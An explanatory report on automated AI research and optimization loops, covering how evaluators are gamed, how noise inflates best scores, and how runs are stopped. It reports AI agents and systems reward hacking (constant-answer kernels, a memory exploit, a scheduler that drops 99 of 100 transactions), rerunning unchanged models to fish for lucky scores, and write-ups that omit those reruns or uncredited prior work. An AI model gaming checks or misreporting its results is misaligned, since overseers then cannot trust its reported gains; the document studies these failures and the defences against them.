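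It also proposed new uses for existing drugs against leukaemia. Experts chose three compounds to test from the suggestions with no earlier laboratory evidence, and one, KIRA6, inhibited several kinds of leukaemia cell. It inhibited one kind at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for non-leukaemia cells, but two other kinds required a higher concentration than the non-leukaemia cells did. A researcher could set a target for this concentration because it is measured independently of the tournament, but measuring it took a laboratory experiment.

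### Kosmos: stopping when the question seems answered

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a question. For example, one user asked which chemical changes might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. In each cycle, Kosmos carries out up to ten data analyses and literature searches and adds the findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. The cycles continue for up to 12 hours, until the system judges that it has met the objective (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). It then writes three or four reports.

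This is close to satisficing, since an answer that seems adequate ends the search. But the same system that produces the answer also decides whether it is adequate, so the rule depends on how well Kosmos interprets its own findings. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
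| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos did worst on interpretation, which matters most for deciding whether it has answered a question. That score rests on only 19 statements, so it is imprecise. A typical account of one discovery contains 25 claims, and at Kosmos's overall error rate about five would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also say that experts have to spend considerable time finding the valuable results, because no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

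Kosmos may also complete its objective before it has found everything of interest. The scientists who supplied the questions reported more valuable findings with more cycles, up to the 20 tested. They estimated that the work done in 20 cycles would have taken them about six months, only twice their estimate for 5 cycles. By that measure, later cycles added less on average than earlier ones.

### One model, with and without a score

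In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did research. The agents had a score to raise in one study and a research question to answer in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The result on benchmark *b* is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closes:

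closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0, while one that closes 40% on each scores 0.4. An ordinary average would rank the first method higher, at 0.5. A gate rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

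Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel, sharing their results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search ended after 48 hours or when scores stopped improving. The maximum score was 1, but the agents didn't have to reach it. In two tests on the tendency to give in to users, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

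For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of the agents' advantage may be luck. In 26 of the 1,601 methods submitted across the study, the agents re-ran an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

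*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the problems appeared again.

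The contrast partly reflects different standards. The agents in the first study competed with proposals that took at most a day, while those in the second had to match months of work. There were also only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Even so, having a score changes the skills an agent needs. An agent that can score 150 methods needs only one of them to be good, because the scores will show which one it is. Without a score, the agent has to recognize a good approach itself and decide when the evidence for it is strong enough.

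Automation therefore works best where people have already turned the goal into a score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They point out that the agents would have nothing to optimize for a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

### Can learned judges supply the missing scores?

Language models could learn to judge research, which would give open-ended work a score too. Several of the benchmarks used by Chen and colleagues already rely on a language model to grade free-form answers. The model judges a narrow question, such as whether a response makes claims that its source doesn't support, and the researchers validated each benchmark before using it. Under those conditions, a learned judge can supply a usable score. It needn't be perfect, since human reviewers are inconsistent.

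Judging which research is worth doing seems to be much harder. Researchers have started to test models on it. *rTaste* (2026) tests agents' judgment in the early stages of a project, and *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests models' judgment of AI safety proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this judgment by scoring models' proposals on how closely they match what researchers later published. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark compared these proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose tasks and methods similar to the researchers', but rarely the same concrete approaches. This score could penalize a good idea that nobody else had, but experts who reviewed proposals blind gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human work.

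The experts also found that the AI proposals came closest to the real papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that gives too much weight to presentation would therefore overrate them.

Searching for the highest score makes such errors matter more. If the quality of proposals and the judge's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winning proposal's apparent lead over a typical one is error. Running the judge several times would help if its errors were random, but not if it made the same mistake each time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research that is hard to supervise, humans and agents can both miss systematic errors and become falsely confident. Out of a similar concern, Google advises AlphaEvolve customers not to use a model's raw grades as the score.

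A correct verdict from a judge may not be enough to improve the research. The agents working on the two unpublished papers regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they stopped before the papers met the agents' own standard for success.

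Learned judges are more promising where an experiment will eventually show whether they were right. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it. Each completed experiment would then correct the model's predictions. A model that judges a paper's importance would be corrected much more slowly, because it can take years to find out which papers mattered.

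## Checking that a higher score is a real gain

A candidate can score higher without being better, either because it exploits a gap between what the evaluator measures and what the user wants (reward hacking) or because it got lucky on a noisy measurement. Both become more likely as a search gets longer, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a loophole or get a lucky score, and the selection rule keeps whatever scores highest. Rerunning a candidate helps detect a lucky score, which tends to drop, but usually not a reward hack, which tends to get the same high score again.

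### Loopholes in the evaluator

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that it said made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Within about a day, outside programmers found that a kernel listed as roughly 150 times as fast as PyTorch was about three times slower. The evaluation code had apparently left the reference program's answer in memory, so the kernel could reuse it and pass the correctness check without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluator, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the evaluator and said it would revise the paper.

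Hari and colleagues, the Nvidia team that gave agents an estimate of the hardware limit, later checked kernels from Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 57 problems, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct, then the next fastest, until it found an acceptable one. It reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52. Because the review started with the fastest kernels, the high rejection rate applies to those and not to the archive as a whole. The accepted kernels were 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch in the geometric mean.

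Hari and colleagues found the same problem in their own agents. The worst case was GPT-5.2 working in their simplified programming language. Its geometric mean speedup was 2.85, but would have been 5.34 if they had counted every kernel that passed the correctness test. Most of that inflation came from gaming. Part of such inflation also comes from kernels that only call PyTorch's existing library. Those give right answers, but Hari and colleagues excluded them because they were testing whether agents could write new kernels.

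Some of the kernels that gamed the score returned a stored or constant answer. Others skipped a step, calculated part of the output and filled the rest with zeros, or replaced a complicated function with a simple one fitted to the size of the test inputs. Constant answers were common with GPT-5.2 and rare with the weaker models, probably because working out a constant that will pass takes some skill.

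It can be hard to say what counts as cheating, as one KernelBench task shows. The program multiplies matrices, takes the largest value in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies a standard function called GELU. Taking the largest value leaves a single number in each row, which is also the row's mean, so the subtraction always gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is therefore correct for every possible input. Hari and colleagues accept that someone could call this a valid optimization, but it doesn't show how fast an agent can make a matrix multiplication. They left the task out of their 59 problems, so it doesn't affect the 1.9.

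Mathematical evaluators have loopholes too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner often saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in a problem's set-up instead of solving it. They mention evaluators that rely on unreliable answers from cheap language models, and evaluators that check a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only a finite number of points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100π*x*) is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere else. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. To close the loophole, the evaluator has to bound the function over each whole interval between grid points, which takes more computing and mathematical work.

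Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, describe a loophole that came to light only because they ran so many searches. They ran three open evolutionary systems on several tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations per system and task. In one task, the program must put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly, and if they take a total time *T*, it scores

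score = 1,000,000 / (1 + *T*)

In a task to schedule 100 transactions, the evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. The highest-scoring program from a system called AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction and dropped the other 99. Its schedule finished in a time of 46 and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this. An experiment with three runs, which is more than most papers report, would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. The two runs also inflate AdaEvolve's mean score, which was 4,766 over 40 runs, compared with 4,255 and 4,229 for its two rivals. If these two runs each scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

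### Gates, alarms and code review

An exploit does much more damage when a loop builds on its best candidate. The exploit gets the top score, so it becomes the parent of later candidates, and a legitimate candidate can't beat it. Hari and colleagues found that once an agent had gamed the test on a problem, its later attempts tended to inherit the shortcut. A check is therefore much more useful during the run than after it. Hari and colleagues checked afterwards, which removed false results, but the agents had already used attempts to refine them.

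The easiest check to add is a better gate. In the transaction task, one more line of code could count the transactions. Gates work well against a known loophole, but the loophole in the always-zero task gets past any test that compares outputs, however many random inputs the evaluator tries.

Hari and colleagues therefore flag any kernel whose running time is more than 10% below the shortest time the hardware allows, since it has probably skipped some of the work. A 150-fold speedup should have been flagged by such a check. By *SOLAR*'s figures, PyTorch typically takes about 55 times the minimum even on whole architectures, so a real 150-fold speedup would be impossible on a typical problem.

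The alarm can flag a real gain or miss a false one. For the matrix product that needs at least 0.139 milliseconds on an H100, it would go off below 0.125 milliseconds. A kernel using the 1969 algorithm has an arithmetic limit of about 0.122 milliseconds, so a nearly perfect one could set off the alarm without skipping any work. Far more often, the alarm misses a false gain. If dropping a step cuts a kernel's time from 0.50 to 0.30 milliseconds, the gain is false, but the alarm doesn't go off because the new time is still more than twice the minimum. Hari and colleagues' alarm seldom went off because most of the gaming kernels were too slow to beat the hardware limit.

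Catching the rest required a language model to review the code. It compared each kernel with the reference program and a description of the work the kernel should do, then classified it as having no issues, minor issues or gaming. Minor issues included a small approximation, or stored weights that would go out of date if someone changed the model being run. The filtered speedups depend on how the reviewer separated minor issues from gaming.

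Telling the agent not to cheat takes less effort than any of this. Hari and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini, repeating four of their set-ups with added instructions not to game the test or rely on PyTorch alone. Attempts that only called PyTorch fell from 536 to 95, but attempts that gamed the test rose from 97 to 126. An agent can easily check whether it has written its own kernel, but it has to judge which shortcuts count as gaming.

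### The best of many noisy scores

An evaluator with no loopholes can still rank candidates wrongly if its measurements are noisy. Training the same small model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different values of val_bpb, and a kernel's running time varies with the chip's temperature.

Suppose *n* candidates are equally good, with a true score μ, and each measurement adds independent noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best measured score is below μ + *x*σ only if all *n* scores are. The probability of that is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. For *n* = 100 this reaches one half at *x* = 2.46, so the best of 100 equal candidates will more often than not look at least 2.46 standard deviations better than it is. Averaging over all possible values gives

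E[best score] = μ + σ ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The last column below applies this to autoresearch, using the standard deviation of 0.001 that *AutoScientists* measured for val_bpb.

| Equal candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | In bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 0.0031 |
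| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.0039 |

Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and going from 100 to 700 adds only 0.6 standard deviations. When candidates differ in quality, the average overstatement is usually smaller than in the table and never larger, because the noise in the winning score can't exceed the largest noise in the set.

We can use this noise estimate to work out the most that luck is likely to have contributed to a gain. One of Karpathy's early runs lowered val_bpb by 0.0282 in 126 experiments. The best of 126 random draws is expected to be 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, or 0.0026 here. On average, then, picking the luckiest result could explain at most about 9% of the gain. The baseline was measured only once, so it might have been off by another 0.001 or so. Most of the improvement was therefore real, assuming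 that the noise on Karpathy's machine was similar.

The individual steps are much less certain. A 0.0005 drop in val_bpb is half a standard deviation, which often happens by chance. Noise can also make the loop reject good changes. After 100 equally good candidates, the best recorded score is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the model's true performance. A new change that improves the model by one standard deviation then beats that record only if it also gets 1.5 standard deviations of luck, which happens about 7% of the time. If the agent measured the current best again before each comparison, the change would score better about 76% of the time, but every experiment would take twice as long.

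The results of whole agent runs are also noisy. With guidance from the hardware limit, GPT-5-mini achieved a speedup of 1.56 in the first experiment, but only 1.22 when Hari and colleagues repeated it. The repeat included the new instructions against gaming, so the drop may not be due to chance alone. But the drop of 0.34 is larger than the 0.29 that the guidance had seemed to add in the first experiment. The guided agents still outperformed the unguided ones in the repeat.

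### How many records would chance produce?

The number of changes an agent keeps is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If 83 scores were pure noise, some would still be records. The first score always is. The second is higher than the first half the time, and in general score number *k* is the best so far with probability 1/*k*, since each of the first *k* scores is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records is therefore

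1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 ≈ 5.0

This holds for any noise distribution, as long as the scores are independent and no two are equal. The standard deviation of the count is about 1.8.

In autoresearch's published log of 83 experiments, the agent kept 15 changes. If the scores had varied only through noise, the chance of 15 or more record scores would be below 1 in 10,000, so at least some of the changes were real improvements.

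The log may contain fewer real gains than the ten left after subtracting 5 from 15, because noise can produce a new series of records after each real gain. Suppose only four changes help, each by more than the noise, and the rest have no effect. If the four are spread evenly, they divide the log into five stretches of about 17 experiments. Each stretch has its own score level and produces about 3.4 records on average. That makes 17 records, or 16 without the baseline. Four real gains could therefore account for a log with 15 kept changes, most of them due to luck.

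The comparison is rough for other reasons too. Many changes make the model worse or crash the script, so there are fewer chances for lucky records than assumed in the formula. Karpathy also instructs the agent to weigh the simplicity of the code, so it may keep a change that doesn't set a record or discard one that does.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists changes of random seed among the autoresearch modifications that worked, but those gains were almost certainly luck. The seed only determines which random numbers the training uses, so there's no reason to expect a seed that gives a lower val_bpb to help a different model. Karpathy described all the adjustments as "real", which is more plausible for the optimizer settings and the scaling factor.

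### Repeated runs

The direct way to reduce noise is to repeat the runs and average them. Averaging *r* runs divides the standard deviation σ by √*r*, and the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*r*). The agent would need eight runs of the old version and eight of the new, or 80 minutes of training, for a true gain of 0.001 in val_bpb to equal two standard deviations of that difference. An eight-hour night would then allow six comparisons instead of 96 experiments. A gain of 0.005 would equal 3.5 standard deviations with a single run of each version, so repeating every experiment wastes most of the effort.

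Running each candidate once and repeating only the apparent winners takes less compute. For the published log, repeating the baseline and each kept version eight times would still take 128 runs, or almost 11 hours, which is longer than the 83 experiments took. The new scores should replace the original one instead of being averaged with it, because the agent selected the original for being high.

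The time needed to check a score by repeating runs depends on how long each run takes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes agents competing to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, and measures every solution by running it 200 times. Autoresearch's runs take five minutes each, so 200 repeats would take nearly 17 hours for each candidate.

Repeating training runs matters most when a contest fixes the required quality and rewards speed. In the image contest, most of the gains by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from training for less time. Both models, in every run, cut the baseline's 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. When the classifier only just meets the standard on average, a single training run meets it about half the time. An agent could therefore get a slightly too short schedule accepted by trying again.

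Stricter verification can change a result as much as a new idea can. The baseline in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment had been accepted on the contest's leaderboard at 3,250 training steps, but the same script needed 3,290 to pass the company's own, stricter verification. That 40-step difference equals the margin by which Codex had beaten the human record in May.

Repeating a whole search tests something different from repeating a measurement. Oved and colleagues show this with Cloudcast, a task in which programs plan how to send data cheaply to many cloud sites. The table gives the expected score, in thousandths, for one run and for the best of 40.

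| System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

The Cloudcast evaluator has no noise, so the table's score for EvoX's best program is accurate, and a user who wants a program can rely on it. But publishing 1.82 as EvoX's score would mislead readers who planned to run the system once, because EvoX was the worst of the three for a single run. A fair comparison of systems needs the same number of runs for each, and Oved and colleagues used 8,000 candidates per system and task to make theirs.

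### Held-out data and larger models

Repeated training doesn't show whether a higher score came from a lucky set of test questions. Suppose 100 models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on a 1,000-question test. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 73.6% on average. Repeating the test will give about the same score, but on 1,000 new questions that model's score will drop to about 70%. Similar models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

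A held-out check requires a second set of 1,000 questions that the search can't use. If the user looks at the held-out score, changes the set-up and searches again, the check becomes less reliable, because the held-out questions have started to influence the selection. Novikov and colleagues kept data back in this way, as did Chen and colleagues.

Held-out data also catches some reward hacking. For example, a kernel fitted to one input size will fail on others. But new data doesn't help if the flaw is in the evaluator, as in the transaction task, because a program that schedules only one transaction out of 100 can do so with any workload.

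A stricter check is to try the changes on a larger model. Karpathy did this with the 20 improvements from the two-day run, and the larger model's training time fell by 11%. If all 20 had been luck, there would have been no reason for it to fall. Because the test covered all the changes together, it shows that the set as a whole is useful, but some of the 20 may do nothing or slow training down. The test took 1.80 hours, about as long as 22 ordinary experiments, and testing each change separately at that size would take about 36 hours. A failure would also be harder to interpret than a success, since a change can help a small model but not a large one.

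### When the agent reports its own gains

When an agent also writes up its results, the write-up can add errors to those in the scores. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

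On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Owen's full report (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5 at 2%.

Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they launched nearly identical training runs and took the best results. By the formula above, taking the best of ten runs of an unchanged method adds about 1.5 standard deviations to its score. Both models acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out. Chen and colleagues' agents had occasionally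 done the same. Exploiting selection noise this way is a form of reward hacking, and readers can't detect it from the final paper. An auditor needs the log of every run, including abandoned ones and repeats, because the expected overstatement depends on the number of runs.

Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of methods that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research, which removes part of the reason for automating it. The test covers only one research problem and one human method, so the percentages could be quite different with another problem or method.

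Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, though below SDPO's, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, and its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Repeated runs or held-out data would probably have confirmed the gain, because the improvement was real, but they would not have shown that the idea was someone else's. Epoch's reviewers noticed this from the record of the agent's work, which showed that Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO".

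## Finding what ends a run

Even after a gain is confirmed as real, the search continues until a rule, a fault or a person stops it. To find out which, an auditor has to check the settings, the agent's instructions and the script that drives the loop, because any of them can contain a stopping rule that the others lack.

### Four kinds of ending

A run can end because it has spent its budget, because progress has stalled, because it has reached a target, or because a person has intervened. After *n* candidates, let *b* be the best score so far and *m* the number of the candidate that set it. A program can check the first three conditions by itself:

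- budget spent: *n* ≥ *N*
- progress stalled: *n* − *m* ≥ *w*
- target reached: *b* ≥ *s*

Here *N* is the number of candidates allowed, *w* is the no-progress window and *s* is the target. Intervention has no formula, since a person can stop a run for any reason.

A no-progress window can end a run too early. In the invented run on the 50-point puzzle, candidates 2 and 3 did not improve on the first score of 131, so a window of two would have ended the run before candidate 4 scored 150.

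Runs also end in ways nobody planned. The software can crash, and agents with hours left sometimes just quit, as many did on PostTrainBench.

### AlphaEvolve's run settings

The speed of the evaluator determines which of AlphaEvolve's two default budgets, 100 programs or 24 hours, ends a run. By default, AlphaEvolve works on one program at a time, so it finishes 100 in 24 hours only if each takes less than 14.4 minutes to write and test. Google Cloud advises users to cut off any test after 30 minutes. If every test took that long, the time limit would end the run before the fiftieth program. At the maximum settings, a run handles 30 programs in parallel for seven days, and it would reach the limit of 100,000 programs only if each took about three minutes or less.

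AlphaEvolve also pauses a run after a period of inactivity, which is two hours in its global location and five hours in its US and EU locations. Users can shorten this period, but the service ignores longer settings without showing an error. A run can therefore pause without anyone deciding to stop it. For example, Google Cloud warns that its safety filters can silently discard candidates, which leaves the user's machine waiting for candidates that never arrive.

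The status COMPLETED can also mislead, because it refers to the budget, not the score. Google Cloud calls this a terminal state but lets users resume a completed run.

The sample log in Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* uses similar language. It starts with the setting "target=10 programs", where the target is a budget for how many programs to evaluate. At the end, the log records that the run has met its stopping criteria because ten out of ten programs have gone through the evaluator.

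The run settings have no field for a target score, but the user can add a target because AlphaEvolve only writes the candidates. In the tutorial, a script on the user's machine requests a candidate, tests it and sends back the score. The task is to fit 26 circles inside a square and maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve's best-known result on this task is 2.635.

A user who would be satisfied with 2.635 could edit the script to stop requesting candidates and send the service a stop command once a score reaches that number. Overlapping circles score minus infinity, so an illegal packing could never trigger the rule. On a task with noisy scores, the script could retest the candidate before stopping, so that one lucky measurement doesn't end the search.

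If the script only stopped asking for candidates, the run should pause automatically after the idle period. Google Cloud's records would then show a paused run, and only the user's script would show that the run had reached a target.

### OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve

Open-source systems of the same kind differ in the endings they offer.

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The examples in its README set a number of iterations, from 50 to 1,000, but no target score, though the code may still support one. A proposed revision of *CLAUDE.md*, the project's guide for coding agents, lists a setting called `early_stopping_patience`, which limits how long a run can continue without progress. OpenEvolve also has a separate sample configuration for early stopping, which suggests that users have to turn it on.

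GEPA, which optimizes prompts, code and other text, has built-in rules for all four kinds of ending. It can stop after a set number of evaluator calls or a set time, after a number of iterations without improvement, or when the best validation score reaches a threshold. A person can stop it from the keyboard or by creating a file named `gepa.stop` in the run's folder. GEPA checks for this file if the user has named a folder for the run. A monitoring program can also create the file, so its presence doesn't prove that a person intervened.

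Almost none of these stopping rules are on by default. GEPA's *EngineConfig*, the official list of settings, leaves the limits on evaluator calls and new candidates empty. The setting for extra rules, including the target and the no-progress window, is also empty, according to GEPA's description of its configuration. The user has to choose what ends a run, and the documentation recommends always setting a maximum budget.

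A GEPA run with several stopping rules normally ends as soon as any one of them applies, but users can require all of them to apply at once. One documented example requires both 100 evaluator calls and a score of 0.9, with no other limit, so the 100 calls act as a minimum instead of a maximum. A run stuck at 0.89 would continue until someone stopped it, which is the sort of runaway search that the same documentation warns against.

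Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve runs for 50 generations by default. The run settings in its *Core Runtime API* also include an optional spending cap, but neither a target nor a no-progress window. Another setting, `early_stop_threshold`, applies when ShinkaEvolve tests a candidate several times. It lets ShinkaEvolve skip the remaining tests once it can determine how the candidate compares with the threshold, but it doesn't end the run.

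Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* also describes an option that detects a stall, but it responds by searching elsewhere, starting a new island after 100 generations without improvement. The option is off by default, and turning it on would have no effect in a default run, which lasts only 50 generations.

### Targets in general optimizers

General optimization libraries search for the inputs that give a function its best value, and people often use them to tune hyperparameters. A target score is a standard option in these libraries. Gradient-Free-Optimizers' *Stopping Conditions* lists an iteration limit, a time limit, a target score and a no-progress window, and the search ends when any one of them is met. In an example for tuning a model, the search stops after 200 iterations, after two hours, after 30 iterations without improvement, or when accuracy reaches 98%.

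Other libraries have similar options. optimagic has a target value, and EvoLib's *Configuration Parameters* lists both a target and a window. All of these are off by default. spotoptim's *Early Stopping with max_restarts* notes that SMAC3, another tuning library, can stop when it reaches a target cost.

A general-purpose tool could hardly have a default target, because the right number depends on the user's score. A target of 0.95 might be excellent for accuracy but meaningless for a kissing number. If the score is negated latency and the baseline scores −120, no candidate could reach 0.95. A no-progress window avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the score has risen, and some tools turn one on by default. GOLEM, an evolutionary optimizer, stops after 50 iterations without progress and also has a five-minute time limit. evo, a plugin that has coding agents improve code in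 rounds, stops after five rounds without improvement.

The numbers aren't directly comparable, because each tool counts something different. A round in evo can include several agents working in parallel, each with its own allowance of attempts. spotoptim counts complete restarts of the search, so its window covers many more evaluations than the same number of iterations would.

A tool can set a default target when every user's score has the same scale. ADK-Rust's command-line tool, *adk-cli 0.8.2*, includes an optimizer that rewrites an AI agent's instructions and scores them on a set of test cases. Its default target is 0.9, and it tries at most five iterations. Treating 0.9 as good enough for every agent is a strong assumption, but the default does make satisficing the normal behaviour.

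A missing default target is weak evidence of what a tool's designers wanted, since the user has to supply the number anyway. It is stronger evidence when the run settings have no place to enter a target at all, as with AlphaEvolve.

### Autoresearch with limits added

Karpathy's autoresearch has a time limit for each experiment and an order never to stop. Some loops that copy it add limits on the whole run.

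One of these, nickzren's *autoloop*, applies the same cycle to any code repository, including websites and documentation. By default, it stops after ten attempts or 60 minutes. If each attempt took five minutes, as in autoresearch, the run would reach the attempt limit first, after about 50 minutes. Users can remove either limit by setting it to zero. The `done_when` setting, which is off by default, ends the run when the score crosses a threshold.

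These limits are instructions to the agent. The README says that the framework is a text file and that, in this version, no code enforces its safety rules, so nothing in the framework would stop an agent that lost count from going past ten attempts. An agent can also ignore an order to continue, as Karpathy found with Codex, but that wastes a night, whereas ignoring a limit can let the agent keep spending money.

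GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, has a separate project with almost the same name, *Autoloop*. It lets a user describe a goal in a GitHub issue and supply a command that prints a score. An agent then proposes changes on a schedule, and the loop keeps those that improve the score. The suggested goals include moving a codebase to another language and reaching 100% test coverage, meaning the tests run every line of code. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a run with that goal can reach the maximum score.

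The README for GitHub Next's *Autoloop* divides tasks into two types. An open-ended task runs indefinitely. A goal-oriented task has a `target-metric`, and when the score reaches it, the system labels the task completed and stops working on it. GitHub Next tells agents that help create a task to always ask the user which type they want. A user who follows that process has to consider whether any score is enough, whereas AlphaEvolve's settings don't require that decision.

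Autoloop can work towards a target even when the ceiling is unknown. For the circle-packing problem, the README gives AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635 as the target. Like the next human record in the speedrunning benchmark, this target comes from an earlier result.

The schedule also limits the pace. By default, Autoloop runs every six hours and tries one change to one task. At four changes a day, a single task would take more than a month to reach the 126 experiments in Karpathy's early run. A slow loop on an open-ended task still has no ending, but its owner has much more time to notice and stop it.

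Like ShinkaEvolve, Autoloop can respond to a stall without ending the run. Under its evolutionary strategy, the agent looks for plateaus and changes its approach when it finds one. An auditor who finds code that detects stagnation should therefore check whether it ends the run or only changes the agent's approach.

Other loops replace the score with a description of the finished work. */goooooooal!* introduces Goal, a GitHub Next workflow that keeps working on an issue until the result meets the user's criteria. Its author, Horton, recommends an objective "with an observable stopping condition". The user also describes when the agent should give up because it is blocked, so a run can end without success. Anthropic's Claude Code has a `/goal` command that sets a condition for the agent to achieve. The user can clear the condition at any time. Karpathy's loop also runs on Claude Code, so the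 same agent can work indefinitely or towards a fixed condition, depending on what the user types.

### The systems compared

The commercial code optimizer Weco is typical in relying on a budget to end a run. According to Weco's *Optimizing*, the required `goal` setting accepts only "maximize" or "minimize", so it doesn't set a target score. A run takes 100 steps by default, and the user can add more after it finishes. Weco can also require a person to approve each change before testing it, in which case the run halts if the reviewer stops approving changes.

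In the table, "none described" means that the published description doesn't mention a target, though the code may still allow one.

| System | Score | Known ceiling | Default ending | Optional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Chosen by the user | On some problems | A person stops it | None described |
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | Chosen by the user | On some problems | 100 programs or 24 hours | Only in the user's own script |
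| OpenEvolve | Chosen by the user | On some problems | A set number of iterations | None described |
| ShinkaEvolve | Chosen by the user | On some problems | 50 generations | None described |
| GEPA | Chosen by the user | On some problems | None until the user sets one | Yes |
| Weco | Chosen by the user | On some problems | 100 steps | None described |
| TTT-Discover | Reward for each attempt | On some problems | 50 training steps | None described |
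| autoresearch | −val_bpb | No | A person stops it | None described |
| nickzren's autoloop | Optional, chosen by the user | On some tasks | 10 attempts or 60 minutes | Yes |
| GitHub Next's Autoloop | Chosen by the user | On some tasks, such as test coverage | None for open-ended tasks | Yes |
| ADK-Rust's optimizer | Result on test cases | Probably 1 | Score of 0.9 or 5 iterations | On by default |
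| Cursor's kernel agents | SOL-ExecBench score | 1, an estimate | Stopped after three weeks | None described |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | Share of the gap closed | 1 | 48 hours or no more progress | None described |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | None for the whole project | None | Budgets for the research stages | Built into the two preparatory stages |
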